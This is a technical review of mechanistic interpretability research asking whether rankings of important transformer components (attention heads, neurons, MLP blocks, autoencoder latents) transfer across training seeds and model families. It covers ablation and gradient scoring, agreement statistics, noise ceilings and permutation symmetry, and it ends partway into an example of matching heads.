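# Whether Rankings of Important Model Components Transfer Across Training Seeds and Model Families

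## Component importance rankings and what it would mean for one to transfer

A component importance ranking lists the parts of a trained neural network in order of how much the network's behaviour depends on each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use these rankings to choose which parts to study first, because a large network has far too many to study one at a time. Each ranking describes only the network it was measured on, but developers keep producing new networks. These include models trained with the same recipe but another training seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights, the data order, or both), fine-tuned versions of existing models, larger models, and models from unrelated companies. A ranking transfers if researchers can learn something from it about another network. They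 can then reuse some of their work instead of starting again with every model.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the studies concern transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, and each layer in a stack then adds to that vector in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, while the stream itself does no processing. A final matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

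Each layer has two sublayers. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write it, the vector for one token after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) comes from the attention sublayer and f(l) from the MLP block.

The attention sublayer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. It gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, uses those weights to average what it reads from them, and writes the result into the current token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the outputs of the heads in a layer add together, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the others in that layer.

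The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number the nonlinear function outputs is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's row in the first matrix determines which inputs it responds to, and its column in the second determines what it adds to the stream.

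A ranked component can be a whole layer, a head, an MLP block or a neuron. The choice greatly affects how many components there are to rank. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### Scoring by ablation

The direct way to find out how much a model depends on a component is to remove it and see what happens. Researchers call this ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the score of a component A in a model M as

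Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P is a measure of performance, in their case the average loss on a task. Something has to stand in for the missing output, though, and here practice varies. Zero ablation puts in zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset. Interchange ablation, or resampling, puts in the output that the component gave on some other input.

All three replacements have drawbacks. Zeros may produce activations that never occur when the model runs normally, which is why *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) prefers the mean. But the mean can have the same problem. Rai and colleagues point out that if a head's outputs all lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no real output falls. An interchanged output is a real one, but it carries information about the wrong input.

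Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, which is what a researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the extra harm from the replacement, which can give later layers false or incoherent information. Their method keeps spoofing low by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. They tested it on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model has to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that occurred only once. For the median component, the best constant did 33% of the damage that the mean did and 11% of the damage that zeros did, so most of the damage measured by zero ablation was spoofing.

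The ablation method also changed the order of the components. Li and Janson used a reference ranking from interchange with a matched prompt, which differs only in the names. The ranking from zero ablation correlated with this reference at 0.59. Those from mean ablation and ordinary resampling both correlated at about 0.83, and the one from the optimal constant at 0.91. These results cover only one small model on one task, but the model was the same throughout, so the differences came from the ablations. A comparison between two networks therefore has to use the same ablation on both, or it will partly measure the difference between ablations.

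Removing components one at a time can also understate their importance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed single heads in a translation model and found that only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount. Removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. That condition matters because two heads that can each do the other's work will both score near zero, even if the model would fail with both removed.

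### Scoring by gradient

Ablation needs a separate run for every component. Ablating the heads of BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, takes 144 runs, and ablating the neurons of a current model takes hundreds of thousands. Attribution avoids this by using gradients to estimate the effects of all the ablations at once.

The gate score of Michel and colleagues is an early version for heads. They multiply the output of each head h by a gate ξ_h, which stands at 1 in the normal model and at 0 when the head is off, and ask how sensitive the loss L is to a small movement of the gate:

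I_h = average over inputs x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

By the chain rule this equals the average of |Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x)|, where Att_h(x) is the head's output. One forward and one backward pass give the value for every head. The absolute value must be taken before averaging, because otherwise a head that lowers the loss on half of the inputs and raises it equally on the other half would score zero, even though the model's behaviour depends on it for every input. Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores within each layer, so in a single ranking across layers, a head can rank high because it stands out in a layer that matters little.

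Attribution patching applies the same idea but allows any replacement. It estimates how a quantity of interest M changes when a component's output a is replaced with a + δ. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ. Setting δ to −a replaces the output with zero, and the estimate is then the quantity inside Michel's absolute value with its sign reversed.

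Attribution patching gives a linear estimate of a component's effect, so it is inaccurate where the true effect is curved. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this curvature comes from later layers and hardly correlates with the curvature at the component itself (r = 0.04). The error can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error on GPT-2 to four of them. The worst error for a ranking is a low estimate for an important component, because low-ranked components don't get inspected. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways this happens and proposed corrections for both. Researchers usually screen every component with the faster estimate and then run real ablations on a shortlist.

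Importance rankings can depend heavily on the method used to estimate importance. Li and Subramani scored the same components of the same models on the same examples with two recent attribution methods, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.36. They also used the methods to extract circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on one task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than one method's circuits for two different tasks.

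### What the rankings are for

The first use of a ranking, deciding which components to examine, depends only on the top of the list, while pruning depends on the bottom. Michel and colleagues removed heads starting with those with the lowest gate scores, and could take out about 20% of the heads in their translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance noticeably fell. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster. Research on pruning by head importance continues; *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines an importance score with a measure of entropy.

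Someone who wants to change one fact or suppress one behaviour in a model needs components that matter for that fact or behaviour and little else. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are this specific by removing, for each task, its own circuit and then the circuits of five other tasks. With heads and MLP blocks as the components, and with one of their two attribution methods, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing the others did on average. A high rank on a task can mean that the component is important for nearly everything. Such a component is a poor target for an edit, though its rank might well transfer more easily to another model.

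### Four claims in one phrase

"The ranking transfers" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

- *The counterpart claim.* For a given component of model A, model B has one that corresponds to it by some stated criterion, such as responding to the same inputs.
- *The importance claim.* The counterpart matters about as much to model B as the original does to model A.
- *The order claim.* Across all the components, A's ranking and B's ranking run in much the same order.
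- *The shortlist claim.* Someone who takes the top of A's list and looks up the counterparts in B will find B's important components.

The counterpart claim can hold while the importance claim fails. As an invented example, suppose two small models, A and B, have six heads each, and every head in A has an obvious counterpart in B. Each figure is the increase in loss after ablating one head alone.

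| What the head does | Model A: loss increase (rank) | Model B: loss increase (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | 0.80 (1) | 0.04 (5) |
| Copies a name from earlier in the text | 0.50 (2) | 0.55 (1) |
| Attends to the matching bracket | 0.30 (3) | 0.35 (2) |
| Attends to the subject of the verb | 0.20 (4) | 0.25 (3) |
| Attends to the last comma | 0.10 (5) | 0.12 (4) |
| Spreads its attention over recent tokens | 0.02 (6) | 0.01 (6) |

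The previous-token head does the same thing in both models, but ablating it in B barely affects performance because the head that spreads its attention also gives later layers enough information about the previous token. A researcher who matched the heads by what they attend to would therefore report perfect agreement. But studying A's two most important heads in B would mean spending half the time on a head that matters little there, and missing the bracket head. The other five heads have the same order in both models, so the order claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

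In larger models, the shortlist claim can also hold when the order claim fails. Most components have scores close to zero, and two models may agree on which few heads matter but rank the remaining hundred in unrelated orders. The ranking would then transfer well enough to choose which heads to inspect, even though a low correlation over the whole list would make it look as if it didn't.

### Universality, and how much of it a ranking needs

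The expectation that anything should carry over between separately trained networks is called the universality hypothesis, and it predates transformer interpretability. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier from four random starts to see whether the networks would learn the same features. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but while some units had a near-perfect match in another network, others had none.

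Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated the hypothesis in its strong form: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They presented it as deliberately speculative and called their evidence anecdotal. That evidence was mainly a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that recurred in different image models. If the hypothesis held in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and look up new models in it. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models especially important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

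*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of universality. Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of them, give the same outputs for the same inputs. Algorithmic universality means that they compute those outputs by the same steps, for example if every transformer trained to sort learned the same sorting method. Representational universality means that different networks represent the same information, such as a token's position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components of different models carry out the same specialised computation.

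A ranking of heads or neurons scores individual components, so for it to transfer, the models must match at the implementation level. Two models could make the same predictions with the same algorithm while one performs a step in its top-ranked head and the other divides that step among three heads, which leaves the top-ranked head without a counterpart. Shared representations don't guarantee a counterpart either, because different components can write the same information. A match at the implementation level supports only the counterpart claim. The two models in the invented example match fully at that level, but the importance claim still fails because a component's importance depends on what the rest of the network can do without it. A ranking of layers may transfer under looser conditions. It might be enough that two models do the same kind of work at the same relative depth, whichever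 heads and neurons do it.

### Measuring agreement, and allowing for luck

To compare rankings across two models, we first need to match the components of one model to those of the other. Index numbers can't be used to match components in separately trained networks, because shuffling the units within a layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Once the components are matched, we can measure how well the rankings agree in several ways.

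*Spearman correlation* compares the whole order. With n components, no ties, and d the difference between a component's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. In the invented example, Σd² is 20 and n is 6, which gives 0.43. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses it to compare head rankings for different tasks within one 66-billion-parameter model, and reports a statistically significant positive correlation for every pair of tasks. A significant correlation can still be weak, because with 1,000 heads anything above about 0.08 is significant at the 1% level.

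Spearman correlation counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top, and the order at the bottom is often noise. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), most heads and MLPs have such low scores at any stage of pruning that any of them could be removed with about equal success. A weighted version of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of components that are in the same order in both lists, can reduce this problem. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it with weights that shrink as 1/(r + 1), where r is the rank counted from zero, so that pairs near the top count most.

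*Top-k overlap* counts the components that appear among the first k in both lists, regardless of order. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) divides this count by k to get a figure between 0 and 1. *Jaccard similarity* divides the count by the number of components that appear in either list. If two top-15 lists share 5 heads, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, and the Jaccard similarity is 5/25, or 0.20, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. Both also depend on k. When *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) widened one of two sets of heads from 20 to 50 and then to 100, the Jaccard similarity between the sets fell each time.

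*Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two rankings at once. Each training run acts as a judge that labels every head "keep" or "prune", and kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*When BERT Plays the Lottery* reports kappa values between 0.15 and 0.32 for agreement among five fine-tuning runs on which heads survive pruning. If every run kept half of the heads, two runs would agree by chance on whether to keep or prune 50% of them, and a kappa of 0.2 would mean that they agreed on 60%.

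Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but overlap and Jaccard figures don't, so the reader has to make the correction. If two rankings of n components are unrelated, each of the top k components in the first has a k/n chance of being in the top k of the second, so the two top-k sets share k²/n components on average. For the top 15 of BERT's 144 heads, that is 225/144, or about 1.6 heads. Four or more heads would be shared by chance about 5% of the time, and five or more about 1% of the time. A study that checks a ranking against a known set of heads also needs a chance baseline. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores rankings of 144 heads by how near the top they place the 26 heads of a known circuit, and gives the chance level as 26/144, or about 0.18.

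The k²/n formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected by chance, which is often false. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Li and Subramani examined, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. Two rankings that both put MLP blocks first will overlap by much more than k²/n, even if they have no attention heads in common. Random sets used for comparison should therefore have the same mix of component types as the real ones, as Li and Subramani's control sets did in their ablations.

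Ties can distort a comparison even more. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads in two small transformers, one trained with three quarters of its weights held at zero. The Jaccard similarity was 0.666 on the examples that both models solved. But many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by index number, which favours the same positions in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same graphs and scores, the similarity dropped to 0.028. They also extracted circuits twice from a single model and compared groups of connections. The similarity was 0.78 to 0.80, while random sets of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

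## Repeated training runs, repeated fine-tuning and repeated measurement

If two models' rankings overlap only a little, the models may work differently, or neither ranking may come out the same if measured again. Telling these explanations apart takes repeated runs, and researchers use "seed" for three different kinds of repetition.

- *Pretraining seeds.* Someone trains the whole model again from new random weights, usually with the data in a new order. The two models share a recipe and nothing else, so index numbers don't show which heads correspond.
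- *Fine-tuning seeds.* Someone takes one pretrained model and fine-tunes it several times. For a classification task this usually means adding an output layer with random weights, which the seed determines, along with the order of the examples. All the runs start from the same pretrained heads, so researchers normally treat heads with the same index as the same head.
- *Analysis seeds.* The network stays as it is. Only the prompts, the random samples or the way of breaking ties change.

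When two pretrained models are scored only once each, differences between their rankings combine variation from training with variation from measurement. Researchers cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from retraining unless they measure at least one of the models repeatedly.

### The released retrainings

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model ten times, so work on pretraining seeds depends on a handful of public releases. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest and describes the earlier ones.

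| Release | Model and size | Runs per size | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | BERT-base | 25 | 28, for 5 of the runs only |
| Stanford GPT-2 replications (2021) | GPT-2, 124M and 355M parameters | 5 | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Pythia, 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 10 | 154 per run |

For MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues retrained BERT with nearly the original settings and different random seeds. Karamcheti and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produced the GPT-2 runs. Pythia is a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. Pythia originally had one run at each size, and van der Wal and colleagues added nine at each of the five smallest sizes, 45 in all.

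A PolyPythias seed normally changes the initial weights and the data order together. The training code shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so each run trains on the same text split differently. At 160M parameters, there are six extra runs, three that change only the data and three that change only the initial weights. The shuffled datasets are public, so researchers can check what text a given run had trained on by a given step.

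Training was mostly stable. Within each model size, accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds, and small classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors recovered information such as parts of speech about equally well in every run. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, a relative of Fleiss' kappa for two judges, which settled at about 0.5 by the end of training. Two runs with the same accuracy can therefore answer different questions correctly, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they contain the same components.

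Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states according to properties of the weights, such as their size and spread. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one, and they departed from the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped. Comparing rankings across all ten runs gives 45 pairs, 17 of which include at least one outlier, so the average agreement could be much lower than ordinary retraining would produce.

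These suites allow comparisons that a single pair of models doesn't. Researchers can measure how much rankings differ between seeds at one size and check whether they differ more between sizes. They can also use the extra 160M runs to test whether the initial weights or the data order affects the rankings more, and the checkpoints to find when in training a ranking settles. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, used the Stanford runs to search for universal neurons.

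The suites lack repeated runs of large models. Pythia goes up to 12 billion parameters, but above 410 million it has only one run per size, plus a second version of the suite trained on a deduplicated copy of the data. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that Madaan and colleagues trained from different seeds in 2024, but those checkpoints aren't public. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different initial weights, data orders and subsets of the data. The variants' output distributions differed but grew more alike during training. However, they compared only outputs and did not identify which components produced them. No developer appears to have released retrained copies of a large model that people use, so any claim about how a ranking would survive retraining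 such a model is an extrapolation from much smaller ones.

### BERT fine-tuned five times

Repeating fine-tuning takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, and it is an easier test for a ranking to pass. If a ranking doesn't hold when the same pretrained weights are fine-tuned again, there is less reason to expect it to hold when the model is retrained from scratch.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* fine-tuned BERT five times on each of the nine language-understanding tasks in the GLUE benchmark, with different random weights in the new output layer each time. After each run, the researchers computed Michel and colleagues' gate score for every head and a matching score for every MLP block. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring MLP block, rescored what remained, and repeated this for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original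 performance. They then continued by removing only heads, and finally only MLP blocks.

The low kappa values in the previous section, 0.15 to 0.32 depending on the task, come from these runs. Some pairs of runs had significantly similar sets of survivors, but the five together did not. The researchers scored every run for a task on the same evaluation set, so the choice of examples can't explain the differences, and a different random output layer was enough to produce them.

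The researchers' explanation is that most heads have low, nearly tied scores, so a slight change in the model can reorder most of the list. Repeated pruning probably amplifies this, because each removal changes the scores of the remaining components. On QNLI, a question-answering task, about 49% of the heads remained when the researchers pruned heads and MLP blocks together, but only 22% remained when they pruned heads alone. With fewer MLP blocks available, the model depended on more of its heads. A small score difference that changes which component is removed early can therefore change many later removals.

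The scores did still identify components that the particular fine-tuned model was using. The researchers compared each surviving set with a random set of the same size and with a "bad" set made up, as far as possible, of discarded components. The full model had an accuracy of 0.92 on QNLI. Straight after pruning, the surviving set scored 0.83, the random set 0.69 and the bad set 0.63. But when the researchers restored the pretrained weights of each set and fine-tuned it again, the three scored 0.89, 0.84 and 0.77. On MNLI, a larger inference task, the same procedure gave almost equal scores (0.80, 0.79 and 0.80). Much of BERT can learn to do what the top-ranked components do, which may be why those components differ between runs.

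The components that survived in all five runs of a task, called "super-survivors", usually held only 10–26% of the model's weights. After another round of fine-tuning, they scored about 10 points lower on average than the full model. On six of the nine tasks, equally small sets of other components did nearly as well. On the other three, the super-survivors could do much better. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, their ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 for a random set.

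Where about half of the heads survive, kappa measures whether runs agree on which side of the middle each head falls. Heads near the middle are nearly tied, so five runs could agree perfectly on the ten most important heads and still produce a kappa of 0.2. The low kappa values are therefore evidence against the order claim and against using one run's list to decide what to prune in another, but they leave the shortlist claim open.

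### Different scores for the same heads

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of run. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) compared two scores directly. They wanted to make training more efficient by freezing some heads, so that each frozen head applies the same attention pattern whatever the input. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads, ranked the heads by how much their attention patterns varied over 32 sequences, and selected the 36 that varied least for freezing. They also ranked the heads by gate score on the same sequences and selected the lowest 36 as candidates for removal.

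In three separately trained models, the two lists shared 19, 19 and 21 of their 36 heads. Unrelated lists would share 9 on average (36²/144). The chance level may be somewhat higher, because the low-variance heads cluster in the early layers and the gate score may favour some of the same layers. In a related comparison, where the two sets had the same number of heads in each layer, Li, Tai and colleagues put the chance overlap at about 13.

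The variance score measures how well a fixed pattern can replace a head, which, as Li, Tai and colleagues point out, differs from how much the head matters. The two results therefore don't reflect a disagreement between measures of importance. A head that always attended to the previous token would have almost no variance, so freezing it would do no harm, but deleting it might do serious damage. Which heads a model can spare depends on whether they will be frozen or deleted.

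Even two scores with the same purpose disagreed. Li, Tai and colleagues tried variance and a score based on how far freezing a head would turn the vector in the residual stream. Each score produced a list of 36 heads to freeze, and the lists shared 23. The researchers also froze heads one at a time and measured the damage. Across the 118 heads that a simple fixed pattern could approximate, the damage correlated more strongly with the residual-stream score (0.81) than with variance (0.72). But when they froze all 36 heads on one list or the other and continued training, the variance list did less damage. It raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.67%, compared with 0.79% for the residual-stream list.

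Rerunning one score on one model gave much steadier results. Li, Tai and colleagues computed the gate scores of each checkpoint twice on the same sequences. The two lists of the top 36 heads had 36, 35 and 35 heads in common for the three checkpoints. Both swaps were between the 36th and 37th heads, which had nearly equal scores. Because the sequences were the same, this checks the arithmetic but doesn't show what would happen with other sequences.

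### New prompts, same network

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how changing the data affects the importance scores of edges, the connections between components. Their figures don't apply directly to heads or neurons, but their argument does. An importance score is an average over a sample of inputs, so it has sampling error.

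The first experiments measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on each input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. This variation alone need not ruin a ranking. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 10%, which is small enough to separate an edge from one half as important. But it is too large to reliably separate edges whose scores differ by 2%, as many do in a list with many near-ties.

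Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and extracted a circuit from each. They used EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between a normal input and an altered one. Averaged over three tasks and three models, the mean Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Circuits were less stable in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model than in GPT-2 small, and fine-tuning the Llama model to follow instructions made little difference. Two sizes from two families are weak evidence that stability falls with size, but if it does, rankings will be hardest to reproduce in the largest models, which people most want to study.

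Analysis settings also mattered. In one comparison on the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG averaged the scores and what it substituted for the missing activations cut the Jaccard similarity to 0.086. The highest possible similarity was 0.36, because one circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10. Agreement was still poor, since these figures imply that the circuits shared only 3 edges.

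Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report circuit similarity across at least 100 bootstrap samples and call a circuit stable only if the mean similarity is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative.

Part of the instability comes from the estimator, and a better estimator reduces it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) noted that EAP-IG weights every step between the two inputs equally, even if the activation moves much more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved. They compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's and overlapped at least as much across samples, often more.

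A better estimator can't remove differences that are really in the model. Wu and colleagues also ranked the edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates (fixed sentences with slots for the words that change). For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly overlapped between groups. An average over all the templates would mix the two groups' rankings and might not describe either group accurately.

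This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues, who found a mean similarity of 0.80 after paraphrasing their prompts, well above the 0.56 from the bootstrap. But they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, where Wu and colleagues report the cleanest split. The two averages therefore cover different tasks, so they are weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling. When comparing models, it is safer to use the same templates in the same proportions for both, because otherwise a change of wording can look like a difference between the models.

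### Heads are steadier than neurons

Repeatability depends heavily on the size of the component. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as BERT predicts hidden words. The task was to fill in a gap in a segment that occurs twice in the protein, sometimes with small changes. They extracted five circuits from each model, each using a different random selection of proteins, and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five.

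| | Appeared in at least one circuit | Appeared in at least four of five | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 heads | 180 | 149 | 83% |
| ESM-C heads | 124 | 102 | 82% |
| ESM-3 neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |
| ESM-C neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 | 18% |

MLP blocks were even more stable, with 45 of 47 recurring in ESM-3 and 32 of 35 in ESM-C. Pomerants and colleagues suggest two reasons why the neurons were noisier. Some neurons may matter only for particular proteins, so they enter a circuit when those proteins happen to be sampled. The procedure also kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, whether or not that layer had a natural cut-off.

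The neuron selections still overlapped far more than chance would predict. Each ESM-3 circuit held roughly 3% of about 200,000 neurons. If the five selections had been unrelated, fewer than one neuron would be expected to appear in four of them, but 3,394 did. For heads, about two would be expected by chance. Both heads and neurons have a core that recurs whichever proteins are sampled, but a single run reveals much less of the core for neurons. If a researcher scores each model once and finds that two models share a third of their top neurons, that may be the most agreement the measurement allows.

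### When the components themselves come from the analysis

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use latents because they are often easier to interpret than neurons. Unlike heads and neurons, latents don't exist until the autoencoder is trained, so the analysis seed determines which latents are available to rank as well as their order.

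Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's latents depend on its random initial weights. They trained two autoencoders on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only those weights. They paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by comparing the vectors that detect the latents and once by comparing the vectors that write them out. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

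By this test, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a partner only slowly. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no partner in the other eight.

The most frequently active latents tended to recur in every run and the rarest in none, although some unshared latents were also quite active. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had clear explanations, so a single run misses features that a researcher would want to see. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are one useful way of dividing up a model's activity but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

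How many latents are shared depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose used a type that allows a fixed number of active latents at a time. Older designs, which penalise activity instead, were more consistent, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders of this older type had found over 90% of latents shared. Longer training also raised the overlap, while more latents lowered it. None of these figures measures importance, so the shared latents may or may not include nearly all of those the model depends on most. Anyone comparing rankings of latents between two language models needs at least one more autoencoder trained on one of the models to show how much disagreement the method produces by itself.

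### The noise ceiling

Imprecise measurement limits how well two rankings can agree, and there is a simple formula for the limit. Suppose that each component has a true score t in a model, and that a researcher measures

x = t + e

where e is a random error unrelated to t. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between components:

rel = Var(t) / Var(x)

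Reliability is also the correlation to expect if the researcher measured the same model twice with independent errors. Now take two models, A and B, with matched components. If the errors in A are unrelated to those in B, they add nothing to the covariance of the measured scores, but they do increase both variances. So

r_observed = Cov(t_A, t_B) / √(Var(x_A) · Var(x_B))

Multiplying and dividing by √(Var(t_A) · Var(t_B)) gives

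r_observed = r_true · √(rel_A · rel_B)

This formula is exact for ordinary correlations between scores and approximate for Spearman's rank correlation. Since r_true can't exceed 1, the highest observed correlation we can expect is √(rel_A · rel_B), which is called the noise ceiling.

If both reliabilities are 0.6, the ceiling is √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6, so two models with identical true rankings would show a correlation of only about 0.6, which many readers would take for a moderate match. An observed correlation of 0.45 would imply a true correlation of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and the models would really differ.

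A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the prompts at random into two halves, scoring the model on each half and correlating the results. This correlation understates the reliability of the full set, because each half contains fewer prompts. If the halves correlate at r, the full set has a reliability of about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to a reliability of 0.6.

The correction can mislead in several ways. Scoring both models on the same prompts may give them some of the same errors, which raises the observed correlation and can push it above the ceiling. Using separate prompts from the same source avoids this. Splitting the prompts captures only the errors that differ between the halves, so if every prompt has the same template, the estimate leaves out the variation between templates that Wu and colleagues found. When reliabilities are very low, a small error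 in estimating them causes a large error in the corrected figure.

The formula also describes the whole list, where near-ties at the bottom may lower the reliability even if the top is stable. For a shortlist, it is better to repeat the measurement and count how many components the shortlists share. If two analyses of one model share 12 of their top 15 heads, and analyses of two different models share 10, the models agree nearly as well as the method allows. If repeated analyses of one model always shared all 15, an overlap of 10 between models would indicate real differences.

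The multi-seed releases also provide a second baseline for comparing model families. Suppose head rankings from two Pythia seeds correlate at 0.5 after the heads are matched, and rankings from a Pythia model and a GPT-2 model correlate at 0.45. Retraining one of the models with a new seed could then produce nearly as much disagreement as there is between the families.

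## Finding a component's counterpart in another network

Before correlating the attention-head rankings of two Pythia seeds, a researcher has to match the heads of one model to those of the other, since heads with the same index number don't necessarily correspond.

### Permutation symmetry

The output of an attention sublayer is a sum over its heads, and the output of an MLP block is, apart from a constant, a sum over its neurons:

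a(x) = head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + head_H(x)

f(x) = φ(w₁·x + b₁) u₁ + φ(w₂·x + b₂) u₂ + … + φ(w_n·x + b_n) u_n

Here w_j and b_j determine which inputs activate neuron j, φ is the nonlinear function, and u_j is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Because the outputs of neurons and heads are summed, and a sum is the same in any order, shuffling the heads of a layer or the neurons of a block changes the weight matrices but not the network's outputs. This property is called permutation symmetry. Li and Shen (2026) give the proof for both cases in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 equivalent orders, and nothing in training favours one of them. Head 3 of layer 5 in one training run therefore has no special relation to head 3 of layer 5 in another.

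Layers have a fixed order. Each layer uses the output of earlier layers, so swapping two of them would normally change the function the network computes. Researchers can therefore compare layer numbers between models of the same depth.

Suppose that a layer of model A has four heads, and that model B is the same layer with its heads in another order.

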